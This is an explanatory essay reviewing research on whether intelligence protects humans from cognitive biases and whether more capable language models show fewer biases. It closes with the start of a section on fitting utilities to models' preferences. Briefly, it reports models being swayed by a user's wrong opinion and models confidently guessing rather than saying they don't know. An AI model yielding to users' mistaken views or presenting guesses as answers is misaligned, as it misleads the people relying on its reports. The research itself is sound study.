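These figures probably understate the link in the general population, because most of the people studied were university students. Universities select on ability, so intelligence varies less among students than among people in general, and a narrower range lowers a correlation. If the correlation among students is 0.30 and intelligence varies one and a half times as widely in the general population, the standard correction gives about 0.43. Stanovich and West accept that such corrections are needed but say that the corrected figures still allow large differences between how intelligent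 people are and how rationally they think.

### Seeing one version or both

The link between intelligence and bias also depends on how the experimenter presents the problem. In the disease experiment, each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the inconsistency appears only when we compare the groups. To test whether intelligence helps, researchers therefore have to check whether the gap in answers between the two wordings is smaller among high scorers. For several classic biases, the gap is about the same size among high and low scorers.

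Asking each person both versions gives them a hint. Someone who has just chosen to save 200 people for certain may notice that a programme under which 400 will die is the same one. More intelligent people are better able to notice this and to work out which answers would be consistent.

LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003) found this pattern with a related trait, need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. People who scored high on it were as susceptible as anyone else to the wording of the first version of a problem they saw. Asking people to justify their choices didn't reduce the effect of wording either. But when everyone answered both versions, the high scorers were more consistent, apparently because more thought helped them once they could compare the two.

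The evidence on framing, the effect of how information is presented, is mixed. In a small study of 86 people, *Memory reflected in our decisions*, Corbin, McElroy and Black (2010) found a clear framing effect in those with a high working memory capacity, who could hold a lot in mind at once, and none in those with a low capacity. They suggest that people with better memories absorb more of the story around the numbers. A larger study points the other way. Zhu and Feldman repeated a well-known experiment with 860 people and largely supported its conclusion that people who are good with numbers are less easily swayed by framing.

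As Kahneman wrote, "much of life resembles a between-subjects experiment", in which each person sees only one version of a problem. A surgeon may tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die from it, but seldom says both. Intelligent people may therefore have a smaller advantage in ordinary decisions than in tests that put the two versions side by side.

### How strong is the link overall?

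A single test item is an unreliable measure, so low correlations could just reflect bad measurement. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, tried to address this by estimating latent variables, which represent what several tests of the same thing have in common, without the random error in each.

They tested 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Georgia Tech and Atlanta. About half had never been to college. Everyone took ten tests of mental ability and four of rationality. The rationality tests were hard. On average, people got 2.3 out of 7 problems like Linda's right, and fewer than one out of ten card problems.

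The latent variables for intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variance. A model in which the two were the same thing fitted the data much worse.

We can work out what this correlation means for individuals if we assume that intelligence and rationality are both normally distributed. People with an IQ of about 130 are two standard deviations above average in intelligence, so their expected rationality is 0.54 × 2 = 1.08 standard deviations above average. Individuals vary around that figure with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.54²) = 0.84. The population average is therefore 1.08 / 0.84 = 1.28 of these smaller standard deviations below the group's average, so about one in ten people in the group will be less rational than the population average. Among people with an IQ of 115, about one in four will be.

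Stanovich coined the word dysrationalia, on the model of dyslexia, for a failure to think and act rationally despite adequate intelligence. A correlation of 0.54 implies that people with dysrationalia are common, even among the highly intelligent. It also implies that an intelligent stranger is much more likely than a random one to reason well about probabilities.

Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that their rationality variable mostly reflects skill at reasoning about probabilities. They also left out one of the four tests, which asked for the chance that a patient has a disease after a positive result, because people who did better on everything else gave answers further from the correct one. This may be because some of its questions omitted a figure needed for the calculation. Still, if people who do better on three tests do worse on the fourth, there may be no single quality of rationality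 for intelligence to correlate with.

The researchers also tested which part of intelligence explains its link with rationality. One candidate is attention control, the ability to stay focused on a goal despite distractions. In one test of it, an asterisk flashes on one side of a screen and you have to immediately look at the other side, where a letter briefly appears. People with more working memory capacity tended to be more rational, with a correlation of 0.44, but this fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, after the researchers took attention control into account. For fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, the correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

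It makes sense that someone who can resist looking at an asterisk can also resist answering "10 cents". But attention control and fluid intelligence were almost indistinguishable in these data. They correlated at 0.93 until the researchers dropped one of the attention tests, so we shouldn't rely much on the exact division between them.

### Where the errors come from

Stanovich has an explanation for why intelligence helps with some biases and not others. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* summarises it as a series of questions. Do you have the knowledge the problem requires? If so, do you notice that you need it? If you notice, can you hold off the intuitive answer long enough to work out a better one?

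A medical example from Stanovich and West shows how people go wrong when they lack the relevant knowledge. A virus infects 1 person in 1,000. A test always detects it, but also gives a positive result for 5% of people who don't have it. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely are they to have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because out of 1,000 people, one has the virus and about 50 others get a false positive, so only about 1 in 51 people who test positive is infected. Medical staff often get this wrong too. A very able person might work out the method without being taught, but an average student who has learned it will usually do better than a brilliant one who hasn't.

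The bat and ball problem is different, because nearly everyone who gets it wrong knows enough to solve it. They don't notice that their answer needs checking. Stanovich describes people as cognitive misers, who avoid effortful thought when an easy answer is available.

Intelligence tests mainly measure the last of the three abilities, sustaining effortful thought once it has begun. As Stanovich and Toplak explain, IQ items don't contain a tempting wrong answer, and their instructions make clear what kind of thinking is needed. Similarly, timing how quickly a driver brakes when an instructor shouts "stop" is useful, but it doesn't measure whether the driver watches the road.

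If this is right, a measure of people's willingness to think again should predict their errors even among people of equal intelligence. Stanovich and Toplak report that it does. Their questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking asks people how much they agree that, for example, changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Scores correlated with all 20 parts of a broad rationality test, and for 17 of them improved on predictions from cognitive ability alone. The Cognitive Reflection Test also predicted performance on a set of 15 rational-thinking tasks better than intelligence measures did, according to *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*. But this is limited evidence, because the test is itself a set of trick questions and many experienced volunteers already know the answers.

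The account does not obviously predict what Thompson et al. (2018) found. They gave people problems in which a stereotype suggested one answer and the statistics another, and asked them to judge sometimes by the stereotype and sometimes by the statistics. People of lower ability found it easier to follow the stereotype, while people of higher ability found it easier to follow the statistics, even under a strict time limit. The statistics also interfered when the higher-ability people were supposed to ignore them. For these people, the correct answer seems to have been the intuitive one, perhaps because they had practised statistical reasoning so much that it had become automatic. If so, intelligence can prevent an error without anyone having to override an intuition.

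### Is a rationality test just another intelligence test?

Critics of Stanovich's programme reply that the gap between intelligence and rationality shrinks as the tests get better. Stanovich, West and Toplak developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, the 20-part test mentioned above, to measure rationality as IQ tests measure intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues note that scores on it correlated at 0.695 with a short ability test made up of antonyms, a word checklist and analogies. That is much higher than 0.20 to 0.35, even though the ability test was rather limited.

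Correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation further. Statisticians estimate the correlation between two qualities, rather than between imperfect tests of them, by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If both tests had a reliability of 0.9, the result would be 0.695 / 0.9 = 0.77. Fewer than one in a hundred people with an IQ of 130 would then be below average in rationality, compared with one in ten at a correlation of 0.54. On this view, the correlations for single biases were weak because studies measured each bias with one or two questions, and rationality is mostly general intelligence plus some education.

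Some of the scoring is also disputable, as Gigerenzer's criticisms would suggest. Burgoyne and colleagues used a problem about Kurt, a single man who works long hours on Wall Street and wears Armani suits. He comes from a sample in which people who live in farmhouses outnumber those who live in condos by about 332 to 1, and the official answer is that he lives in a farmhouse. But if the description is 300 times as likely to fit someone in a condo, the two possibilities are almost equally likely, as the researchers concede. A person who reasoned well could easily lose a point, which would make the link with intelligence look weaker than it is.

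Broad rationality tests overlap heavily with intelligence, as critics say, but not completely. When Burgoyne and colleagues removed everything that general intelligence could explain, scores on their three rationality tests were still correlated. Other researchers found that people who make poor decisions on such tests report more bad outcomes in their lives than others with the same fluid intelligence. But thinking style can add little to the explanation. In one study that Burgoyne and colleagues cite, it explained only an additional 3% of the differences in rationality after accounting for college admission test scores.

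An intelligence test can predict a person's average performance over 20 kinds of problem quite well, but it is a poor guide to whether that person will fall for a particular trick on a particular day.

### Judging your own side

Myside bias appears to be an exception even to this. Stanovich and West found that students with higher ability favoured their own opinions as much as other students did when judging arguments.

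In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer was just as dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban on it. Of these, 51% thought Germany should ban it. Both versions used the Explorer's real figures. Some students may have felt that it wasn't their place to tell Germany what to do, but the gap was no smaller among those of above-median intelligence. The same researchers looked at 15 other beliefs that varied with people's circumstances or politics. For instance, smokers were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller in the more able group for any of the 15 beliefs.

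Stanovich and Toplak find it embarrassing that open-minded thinking doesn't predict myside bias either, since avoiding that bias is close to what open-mindedness means. They suggest that convictions are different from ordinary beliefs. If someone on another planet told you that roses there are always brown, you would accept it, but you would argue if they told you that left-handed people there are morally inferior. Giving up a conviction takes far more detachment than giving up a first answer to the Linda problem.

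They also report that people who show a strong myside bias on one issue often don't show it on another. This helps explain the lack of correlation with intelligence. If the bias depends mainly on the belief and hardly at all on the person, there is no stable difference between people for intelligence to predict.

In a Finnish study, *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 people to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One of them was that the world should not have more nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. On a scale from 1 to 5, people gave fallacies an average of 2.63 when they agreed with the conclusion and 1.98 when they didn't. But those who reasoned better about science, relied less on intuition and were more open-minded were less likely to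 accept fallacies, especially ones that supported their own side. The correlation between this kind of sophistication and accepting a fallacy was −0.39 for arguments on one's own side and −0.11 for arguments on the other.

The two sets of results may be compatible. Marin and colleagues measured thinking styles and scientific reasoning, not IQ, and they told people to be objective and consider only the quality of the justification. The American students got no such instruction. Stanovich's account predicts that ability will help most when people have been told there is a temptation to resist. There was also little room for improvement on the opposing arguments, since almost everyone already rated them poorly.

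### Seeing bias in other people

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency known as the bias blind spot. In 2012 Richard West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich described several biases to participants and asked them how prone they and other people were to each. Participants with greater cognitive ability had, if anything, larger blind spots.

The size of a person's blind spot was generally unrelated to how well that person avoided the biases themselves. This is evidence against the possibility that able people who call themselves less biased are simply giving an accurate report.

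In a *New Yorker* article headlined "Why Smart People Are Stupid", Jonah Lehrer turned this finding into the claim that intelligent people are more susceptible to biases in general. *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that West and his colleagues said the opposite, presenting the blind spot as an exception to research showing that most biases become less common as ability rises. Intelligent people make fewer errors overall, but they may be too confident that they avoid the rest.

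### Using intelligence to defend a belief

Some researchers have gone further and proposed that intelligence can make reasoning about politics worse. The best-known experiment is by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues, who published it in 2017. They showed about 1,100 American adults the results of an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
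| **Did not use the cream** | 107 | 21 |

People who used the cream were less likely to get better than people who didn't (75% compared with 84%). The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number in the table, but numerate people were more likely to notice the lower recovery rate.

Other participants saw the same numbers presented as results from cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with crime going up or down. Numerate people did much better when the correct answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Highly numerate liberals and conservatives therefore disagreed about the table more than less numerate ones did. Kahan proposed that people with strong reasoning skills use them selectively to protect beliefs they value, which he called motivated numeracy.

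Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning* (2019), Connor, Sullivan and colleagues gave a similar task about immigration to 746 people in Western Europe. They reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no sign that the most numerate people were more polarised. In *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Emil Persson and colleagues used a large sample, fixed their analysis in advance, and did not reproduce Kahan's finding. The Finnish study found no evidence that sophisticated thinkers were better at excusing bad arguments for their own side.

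Even where the effect is real, it may not come from a wish to protect anything. People with different politics usually also have different beliefs about the facts, and it can be reasonable to judge new evidence by what you already believe. For example, you would believe a careful friend who said a bus was late, but you would suspect a mistake if the same friend said the bus flew.

For example, two people, Alice and Bob, read a study which concludes that a handgun ban increased crime. Before seeing its conclusion, both think there is a 50% chance that the study is sound, in which case its conclusion is true, and a 50% chance that it is worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. Alice starts out 90% confident that the ban reduced crime and 10% confident that it increased crime, while Bob starts out with the reverse. By the rules of probability, Alice should now think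 there is a 17% chance that the study is sound, and Bob should think there is a 64% chance.

Alice and Bob disagree sharply about the quality of the same study, and neither has made an error. Both also move in the direction of the evidence. Alice's confidence that the ban reduced crime falls from 90% to 75%, and Bob's falls from 10% to about 4%. If Alice had become more confident after reading the study, this explanation would not work, at least in this simple form.

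Kahan asked people what the table showed. Their prior beliefs shouldn't change the answer, but they can affect how carefully people read the table. Someone whose first impression fits their beliefs has little reason to check it, while someone who is surprised may calculate the percentages if they know how. Numerate people on opposite sides would then reach different answers even if they had no interest in defending their political group.

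Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this alternative in three studies published in 2021. They separated the effect of people's political identity from the effect of their prior beliefs about the specific facts. More sophisticated reasoners relied more on their prior beliefs, but the researchers found no evidence that sophistication strengthened the effect of political identity.

This weakens the claim that intelligence makes people worse reasoners, but people who use prior beliefs reasonably can still remain wrong. If Alice got her 90% confidence from people she happened to grow up with, she will keep discounting good studies for a long time. Reasoning skill can't correct for this unless she also uses it to ask where that confidence came from.

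### From people to other minds

All of these correlations describe differences between people, so we can't infer from them what would happen if one person became more intelligent. Able students may do well on the virus problem because they took more mathematics courses, and someone who became equally able without the courses might not do much better on it than before.

Extending the results to a mind unlike ours is even riskier. The people in these studies shared many traits that the correlations don't reveal, such as limited working memory and a dislike of mental effort. A system without those limits might avoid the errors they cause, even if it was otherwise no more intelligent than we are. It might also have weaknesses that no human has, which we couldn't discover from correlations among people.

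Stanovich's distinction between knowing, noticing and overriding may be more useful here than any single correlation. A language model was trained on many explanations of the Linda problem and can give the right answer. But it may still miss the same mistake in a business plan that mentions neither Linda nor probability, and researchers can find out only by testing it.

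## Do more capable AI models still show cognitive biases?

More capable language models reason better about probability and evidence than smaller and older ones, and the newest models solve most of the famous reasoning problems from psychology. But some other biases have declined much less as models have become more capable, and in one set of experiments the larger models chose less rationally than the smaller ones.

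### Where a model's biases come from

A language model can pick up a bias from the human text it learns to predict. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) use the framing effect as an example in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If people write more favorably about a 90% survival rate than about a 10% mortality rate, a model that predicts their writing well will learn the same preference.

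Models can also pick up biases from the people who rate their answers during training. If those people like to hear their own opinions, or care more about losses than gains, the model learns to respond accordingly. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) cites studies by Itzhak and colleagues indicating that a model's initial training on text determines most of its biases, and that later training to follow instructions amplifies them.

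Biases that models learn from human text or approval are copies of ours. The way a model is built can also cause biases, which need not resemble human ones. Most language models process each word using only the words before it, so the first option on a list can affect how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave opinion questions to three models from 2024. The models chose the first option 77% to 79% of the time, compared with about 37% expected from random choice. When the models compared two items, their choice depended on the order of the items in 30% to 66% of cases.

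Some models also lean towards "yes" or "no" whatever the question. Dentella and colleagues list this tendency among the biases that researchers have found only in language models. A model that leans towards "no" might advise against a plan if you ask "Should I go ahead?" but in favour of it if you ask "Should I cancel?"

It is hard to tell which source causes a particular bias. Huang and colleagues attribute the preference for the first option to training, including training on approval, but they also take the similar results from all three models as a sign that architecture matters. People are somewhat prone to choosing the first option in questionnaires too, so the preference may come partly from imitation.

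### What size changes

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases. Working with psychologists, they wrote 220 scenarios, varied the details and the amount of guidance in each, and collected 2.8 million answers. In a typical scenario, you have to choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The second sounds better, even though 89% of the first surgeon's patients survive.

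Every model gave some biased answers. The average share ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a tiny model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network).

Models from different companies differ in much more than size, so it helps to look within one family. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in seven sizes. These are the shares of biased answers for six of them, calculated from Knipper and colleagues' scores:

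| Parameters | All eight biases | Framing | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 57% | 70% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 41% | 65% | 50% |
| 7 billion | 39% | 64% | 53% |
| 14 billion | 34% | 64% | 61% |
| 32 billion | 31% | 40% | 60% |
| 72 billion | 31% | 44% | 60% |

Increasing model size greatly reduced bias up to 32 billion parameters but did not reduce it beyond that. Knipper and colleagues found a similar levelling off across all their models. They also put the benefit of size at 39.5%, but they describe this figure as a share of cases in one place and as the largest reduction in another, so the scores are a better guide.

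Training mattered as well as size. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, gave biased answers 20% of the time, compared with 31% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 of the same size. Much of the difference was in framing bias.

Representativeness bias, which means judging how likely something is by how well it fits a stereotype, didn't fall as models got larger, but this may reflect the scoring more than the models. In one example, you meet an electrician and a therapist. One is wearing overalls and boots, the other smart trousers and a shirt, and the question is which is the therapist. The test treats "it could be either" as the unbiased answer, even though electricians wear overalls far more often than therapists do. The clothes are good evidence, and a model that ignored them would be reasoning badly.

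The scoring of choices about risk is also open to dispute. In one example, the choice is between 100 coins for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 50 = 150 coins on average, so the researchers count taking the 100 as biased. But under expected utility theory, an agent that dislikes risk can rationally take the 100. The researchers also counted irrelevant answers as unbiased, which could make a model that didn't understand the question look less biased than it is. The large differences between models are therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

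Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, also found that larger models were more rational overall on tests from psychology, economics, game theory and other fields. The overall result combines tests that have correct answers, such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, with questionnaires in which the model reports how much it enjoys thinking.

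### Better beliefs, more human preferences

An average over many biases can hide trends that go in opposite directions. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) separated questions about beliefs from questions about preferences. A belief question has a correct answer, such as the probability of an event given some evidence. A preference question asks which of several options the model would choose.

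One of the preference questions comes from Kahneman and Tversky. You have just received $1,000, and you can either take another $500 or toss a coin for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the $500. In another version, you have just received $2,000, and you must either give back $500 or toss a coin to decide whether you give back $1,000 or nothing. Most people then toss the coin. But in both versions, the safe option leaves you with $1,500 and the coin toss leaves you with $1,000 or $2,000. Someone who cares only about how much money they end up with should choose the same way both times.

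The researchers used 16 questions, ten about beliefs and six about preferences, and asked each of 12 models every question 100 times. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. For each company they chose a large model, a smaller model of the same generation, and an older one. They called an answer human-like if it made the same mistake that most people make. The table shows on how many questions each of the large models mostly gave answers of each kind:

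| | Preferences: human-like (out of 6) | Beliefs: rational (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 1.5 Pro** | 5 | 10 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 4 | 8 |
| **GPT-4** | 3 | 8 |
| **Llama 3 70B** | 3 | 5 |

Larger and newer models did better on belief questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was right on all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash on five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on two. On preference questions, however, larger and newer models answered more like humans. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Haiku was mostly rational on the other three, while Opus wasn't mostly rational on any of the six.

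Across all the models, newer ones gave significantly fewer rational answers and significantly more human-like answers to preference questions than older ones. Larger models also gave significantly fewer rational answers than smaller ones of the same generation, but the increase in human-like answers was too small to rule out chance.

More intelligent people tend to be more consistent when they see both versions of a problem. The models in this study also saw both versions together, but the more capable ones were no more consistent than the others. However, the prompt told them to treat each scenario as completely separate, which may have discouraged them from comparing the two.

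Bini and colleagues found the same split in tasks closer to real finance. In one, the models had to forecast the next values of a fluctuating quantity from a chart. Each value was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random shock. If that fraction is 0.2 and today's value is 50, the best forecast for tomorrow is 10. People usually expect too much of today's value to persist. The smaller models made this mistake, while the larger ones were nearly right about the next step.

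The larger models also made the human mistake when they had to forecast five steps ahead. They made it again when forecasting the next step if the researchers told them exactly how the process worked. That information doesn't change people's forecasts.

In another task, the models looked at charts of share prices and decided how much to invest. The larger models' choices depended more on which price movements stood out visually, as people's choices do.

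The researchers guess at a cause for each trend, but they didn't test either explanation. Larger models have seen more data and can compute more, so they may be better at finding the statistical facts that settle a belief question. Newer and larger models may have had more training on human approval, and people may approve of answers that match their own attitudes to risk and loss.

Another possibility is that a larger model is better at guessing what an ordinary person would say. The $1,000 is hypothetical, so the model might treat the question as a request to play a typical human. If so, telling it to play someone else should have changed its answers a lot. But when the researchers told the models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by only about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions.

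More detailed help either had no effect or made the models' answers less rational. On three of the preference questions, the researchers gave the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. Rational answers fell by about 29% and human-like ones rose by about 20%. The summary may have made human behaviour more prominent in the prompt than the instruction to avoid it.

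All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and companies have changed their training methods a great deal since then. The study shows that more capable models can have less rational preferences, but it doesn't show whether that is true of the models people use now.

### Have the models already seen the answers?

Larger models may score better on classic tests of cognitive bias without reasoning any better, because they can remember more of their training text. The Linda problem, the bat-and-ball problem and the problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people appear in many textbooks, articles and blog posts, usually with the correct answer and an explanation, so a model trained on that text can get them right from memory.

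To check whether more capable models still show cognitive biases, researchers can change a problem so that it looks unfamiliar but works the same way. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) did this with probability problems in *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*. They first confirmed that the latest models no longer make the usual mistakes on the classic tests. They then tested eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 50 ordinary textbook exercises and 20 counterintuitive problems, most of them disguised or new.

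The models got 96% of the textbook exercises right but only 59% of the counterintuitive problems. The best model, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, got 84% of the counterintuitive problems right. Accuracy was almost perfect on most of the well-known paradoxes in their original form but fell by more than 20% on average for disguised versions.

One of the disguised problems builds on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door is then the better choice, because it wins the car two times out of three.

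In the new version, there are two sheep and a car. You want one particular sheep, which belongs to a billionaire who will pay a fortune to get it back. The host doesn't know that this sheep is special. You choose a door, and the host opens another door at random from those that hide a sheep. You see the ordinary sheep. Should you switch?

This time you should keep your door. There are three equally likely cases:

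- You chose the special sheep. The host can only reveal the ordinary sheep.
- You chose the car. The host reveals the ordinary sheep half the time.
- You chose the ordinary sheep. The host can only reveal the special one, so what you saw rules this case out.

The first case is therefore twice as likely as the second, so the probability that you already have the special sheep is two thirds. Several models answered "switch", the famous answer to the original problem. Their memory of that problem made them less likely to answer this one correctly.

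Disguising a problem can also make it harder, which would lower scores even without memorisation. Avena and colleagues left one problem out of the comparison for this reason. However, some of the stronger models named the original problem despite the disguise, so the true effect of memory may be larger than the measured one.

The results don't really support the researchers' conclusion that current models "are not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". Many people who get the Monty Hall problem wrong can still reason about probability. Models also did much better on the counterintuitive problems when they reasoned step by step, which would be odd if they were only reciting answers. A safer conclusion is that a perfect score on the Linda problem is weak evidence that a model will avoid the same mistake in an unfamiliar setting.

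Misleading suggestions also caused errors. Accuracy fell by 11% when the prompt included a wrong answer as the user's own opinion, and by 34% when it also included a mistaken explanation written by another model. Every model got worse, and those that reasoned step by step had no clear advantage. Skill at solving the problems was only weakly related to resisting bad arguments about them. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, for example, were among the best at solving the problems without suggestions but were very easy to mislead.

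### Does longer thinking help?

If models make biased judgements because they answer too quickly, they should become less biased when they think for longer. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, using 30 management decisions covering six biases. Each decision had a neutral version and one with an irrelevant addition, such as a number that might act as an anchor. He gave both versions to seven models, varied how much the reasoning models could think, and measured how far the addition moved their answers along a scale.

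In all four model families, the reasoning models were slightly more biased than similar models that answered immediately, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. No model's bias reliably shrank as it thought for longer.

Anchoring was the only bias that clearly shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. The anchor moved answers by an average of 16% of the scale, or about one and a half steps on a scale with 11 options. Wording that makes people more willing to choose an option made the models less willing, which a test for only the human pattern would have missed. This framing effect was twice as large as the anchoring effect.

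The models also leaned away from loss aversion, though this result came from five scenarios whose results varied considerably. Kraishan points out that a decision-maker who maximised expected money would give similar answers. If these models had learned to do that, the more humanlike preferences that Bini and colleagues found in models from 2023 and 2024 may already have disappeared or even reversed.

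According to the theory that biases result from a sensible decision to stop thinking early, more thinking should weaken an anchor. In the anchoring experiment, it didn't. The models may have treated the number as information about the answer, rather than starting at it and adjusting away, as they would in most documents, where people mention numbers because they're relevant.

However, the models reasoned only briefly. Kraishan allowed up to 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words), but Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 600 on average at that setting. GPT-5.1 used about 120 whatever the limit, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit but averaged no more than about 1,600. The study used only five scenarios for each bias and did not include the most capable models of 2026. It is good evidence that a few hundred extra words of reasoning don't remove anchoring, but weak evidence about the effect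 of longer reasoning.

Reasoning did help with the counterintuitive probability problems, probably because they have an answer the model can calculate, and a calculation can expose a wrong first impression. How much to spend on a marketing campaign is a matter of judgement, and a model can reason about it at length without checking whether a number in the prompt has influenced its answer. In models, as in people, ability does little to correct a bias unless something prompts them to look for it.

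In one such prompt, Kraishan told the models to restate, before answering, every number they had seen. Anchoring fell slightly in all five anchoring scenarios, but five is too few to be sure the effect is real.

### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

Epistemic rationality also requires the right degree of confidence. When a well-calibrated forecaster makes many predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them come true. A simpler test is whether a model responds "I don't know" or makes up an answer when it lacks the information.

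Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with difficult factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the percentage it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it is easier to think of as a guessing rate.

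Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis gives a guessing rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The rate for Claude Fable 5.2 works out at roughly 57%. It answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones), so it gave wrong answers to about 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't get right.

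Claude Fable 5.2 therefore shows that knowing a lot doesn't prevent guessing, since no model answered more questions correctly. It gave few wrong answers overall because there was little it didn't know. A model with the same guessing rate that knew only 10% of the answers would be wrong about half the time. A model also doesn't have to know much to recognise when it doesn't know an answer. After Google's models, LFM3-1.7B had the lowest guessing rate, at 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters.

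Capable models guess partly because most tests reward it, as Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced this one. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nothing, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing earns an average of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, so the model should say that it doesn't know. Developers who train and select models on tests without penalties will get models that guess. These models may estimate their chances of being right well and still guess when those chances are low.

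The guessing rate can also change quickly from one model version to the next, which suggests that it depends more on training choices than on general ability. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro got 54% of the questions right on an earlier version of the test and had a guessing rate of 88%, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 43% right and had a rate of 58%. Gemini therefore gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, about 40 per 100 questions to Claude's 33. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that the rate was 38 percentage points lower for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next version. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

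### Would fewer biases mean better decisions?

Dentella and colleagues question whether developers should try to remove cognitive biases from models. Following Gigerenzer, they argue that many biases are shortcuts that work well in the right circumstances. They also argue that a model without biases would not be neutral, because someone has to decide what the corrected answer should be. For example, a self-driving car with a bias towards inaction might stay on course and hit three pedestrians when it could have swerved and hit one. To remove that bias, developers would have to decide whether the car ought to swerve, which is a moral question.

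Consistency isn't enough to make a model's advice good. Suppose a model recommends an operation when it reads that 90% of patients survive and advises against it when it reads that 10% die. If the operation would be best for a certain patient, and each wording is equally common, the model gives that patient good advice half the time. Training could completely remove this framing bias by making the model always recommend the operation, which would be right for this patient, or always advise against it, which would be wrong.

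But this doesn't make the original bias harmless. Unless a patient is indifferent between the two recommendations, one must be worse, whatever the patient cares about, so we can see that something has gone wrong without settling any question of values. Dentella and colleagues reply that a doctor may choose a positive or negative wording because of what they know about the alternatives, in which case the patient can learn something from the wording. That is true of some doctors, but not of an experiment in which a researcher produces both wordings from the same facts, or of a hospital whose software happens to report deaths rather than survivals.

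The objection is also much weaker for beliefs than for preferences. People can reasonably disagree about how much risk to take with $1,000, so a model with less human-like preferences isn't necessarily a better adviser. But in the virus problem, someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being infected. A model that puts it at 95% will frighten people and recommend treatment most of them don't need, which is bad advice whatever they value.

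## Do AI models pursue goals more consistently as they grow more capable?

More capable language models state more consistent preferences than less capable ones. But their mistakes on hard tasks are no more consistent, and in some experiments they are less consistent. Researchers disagree about how much either finding reveals about a model's goals.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, listed 500 outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options.

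To allow for this variation, they gave each outcome a bell curve of possible utilities instead of a single number. The curve for outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

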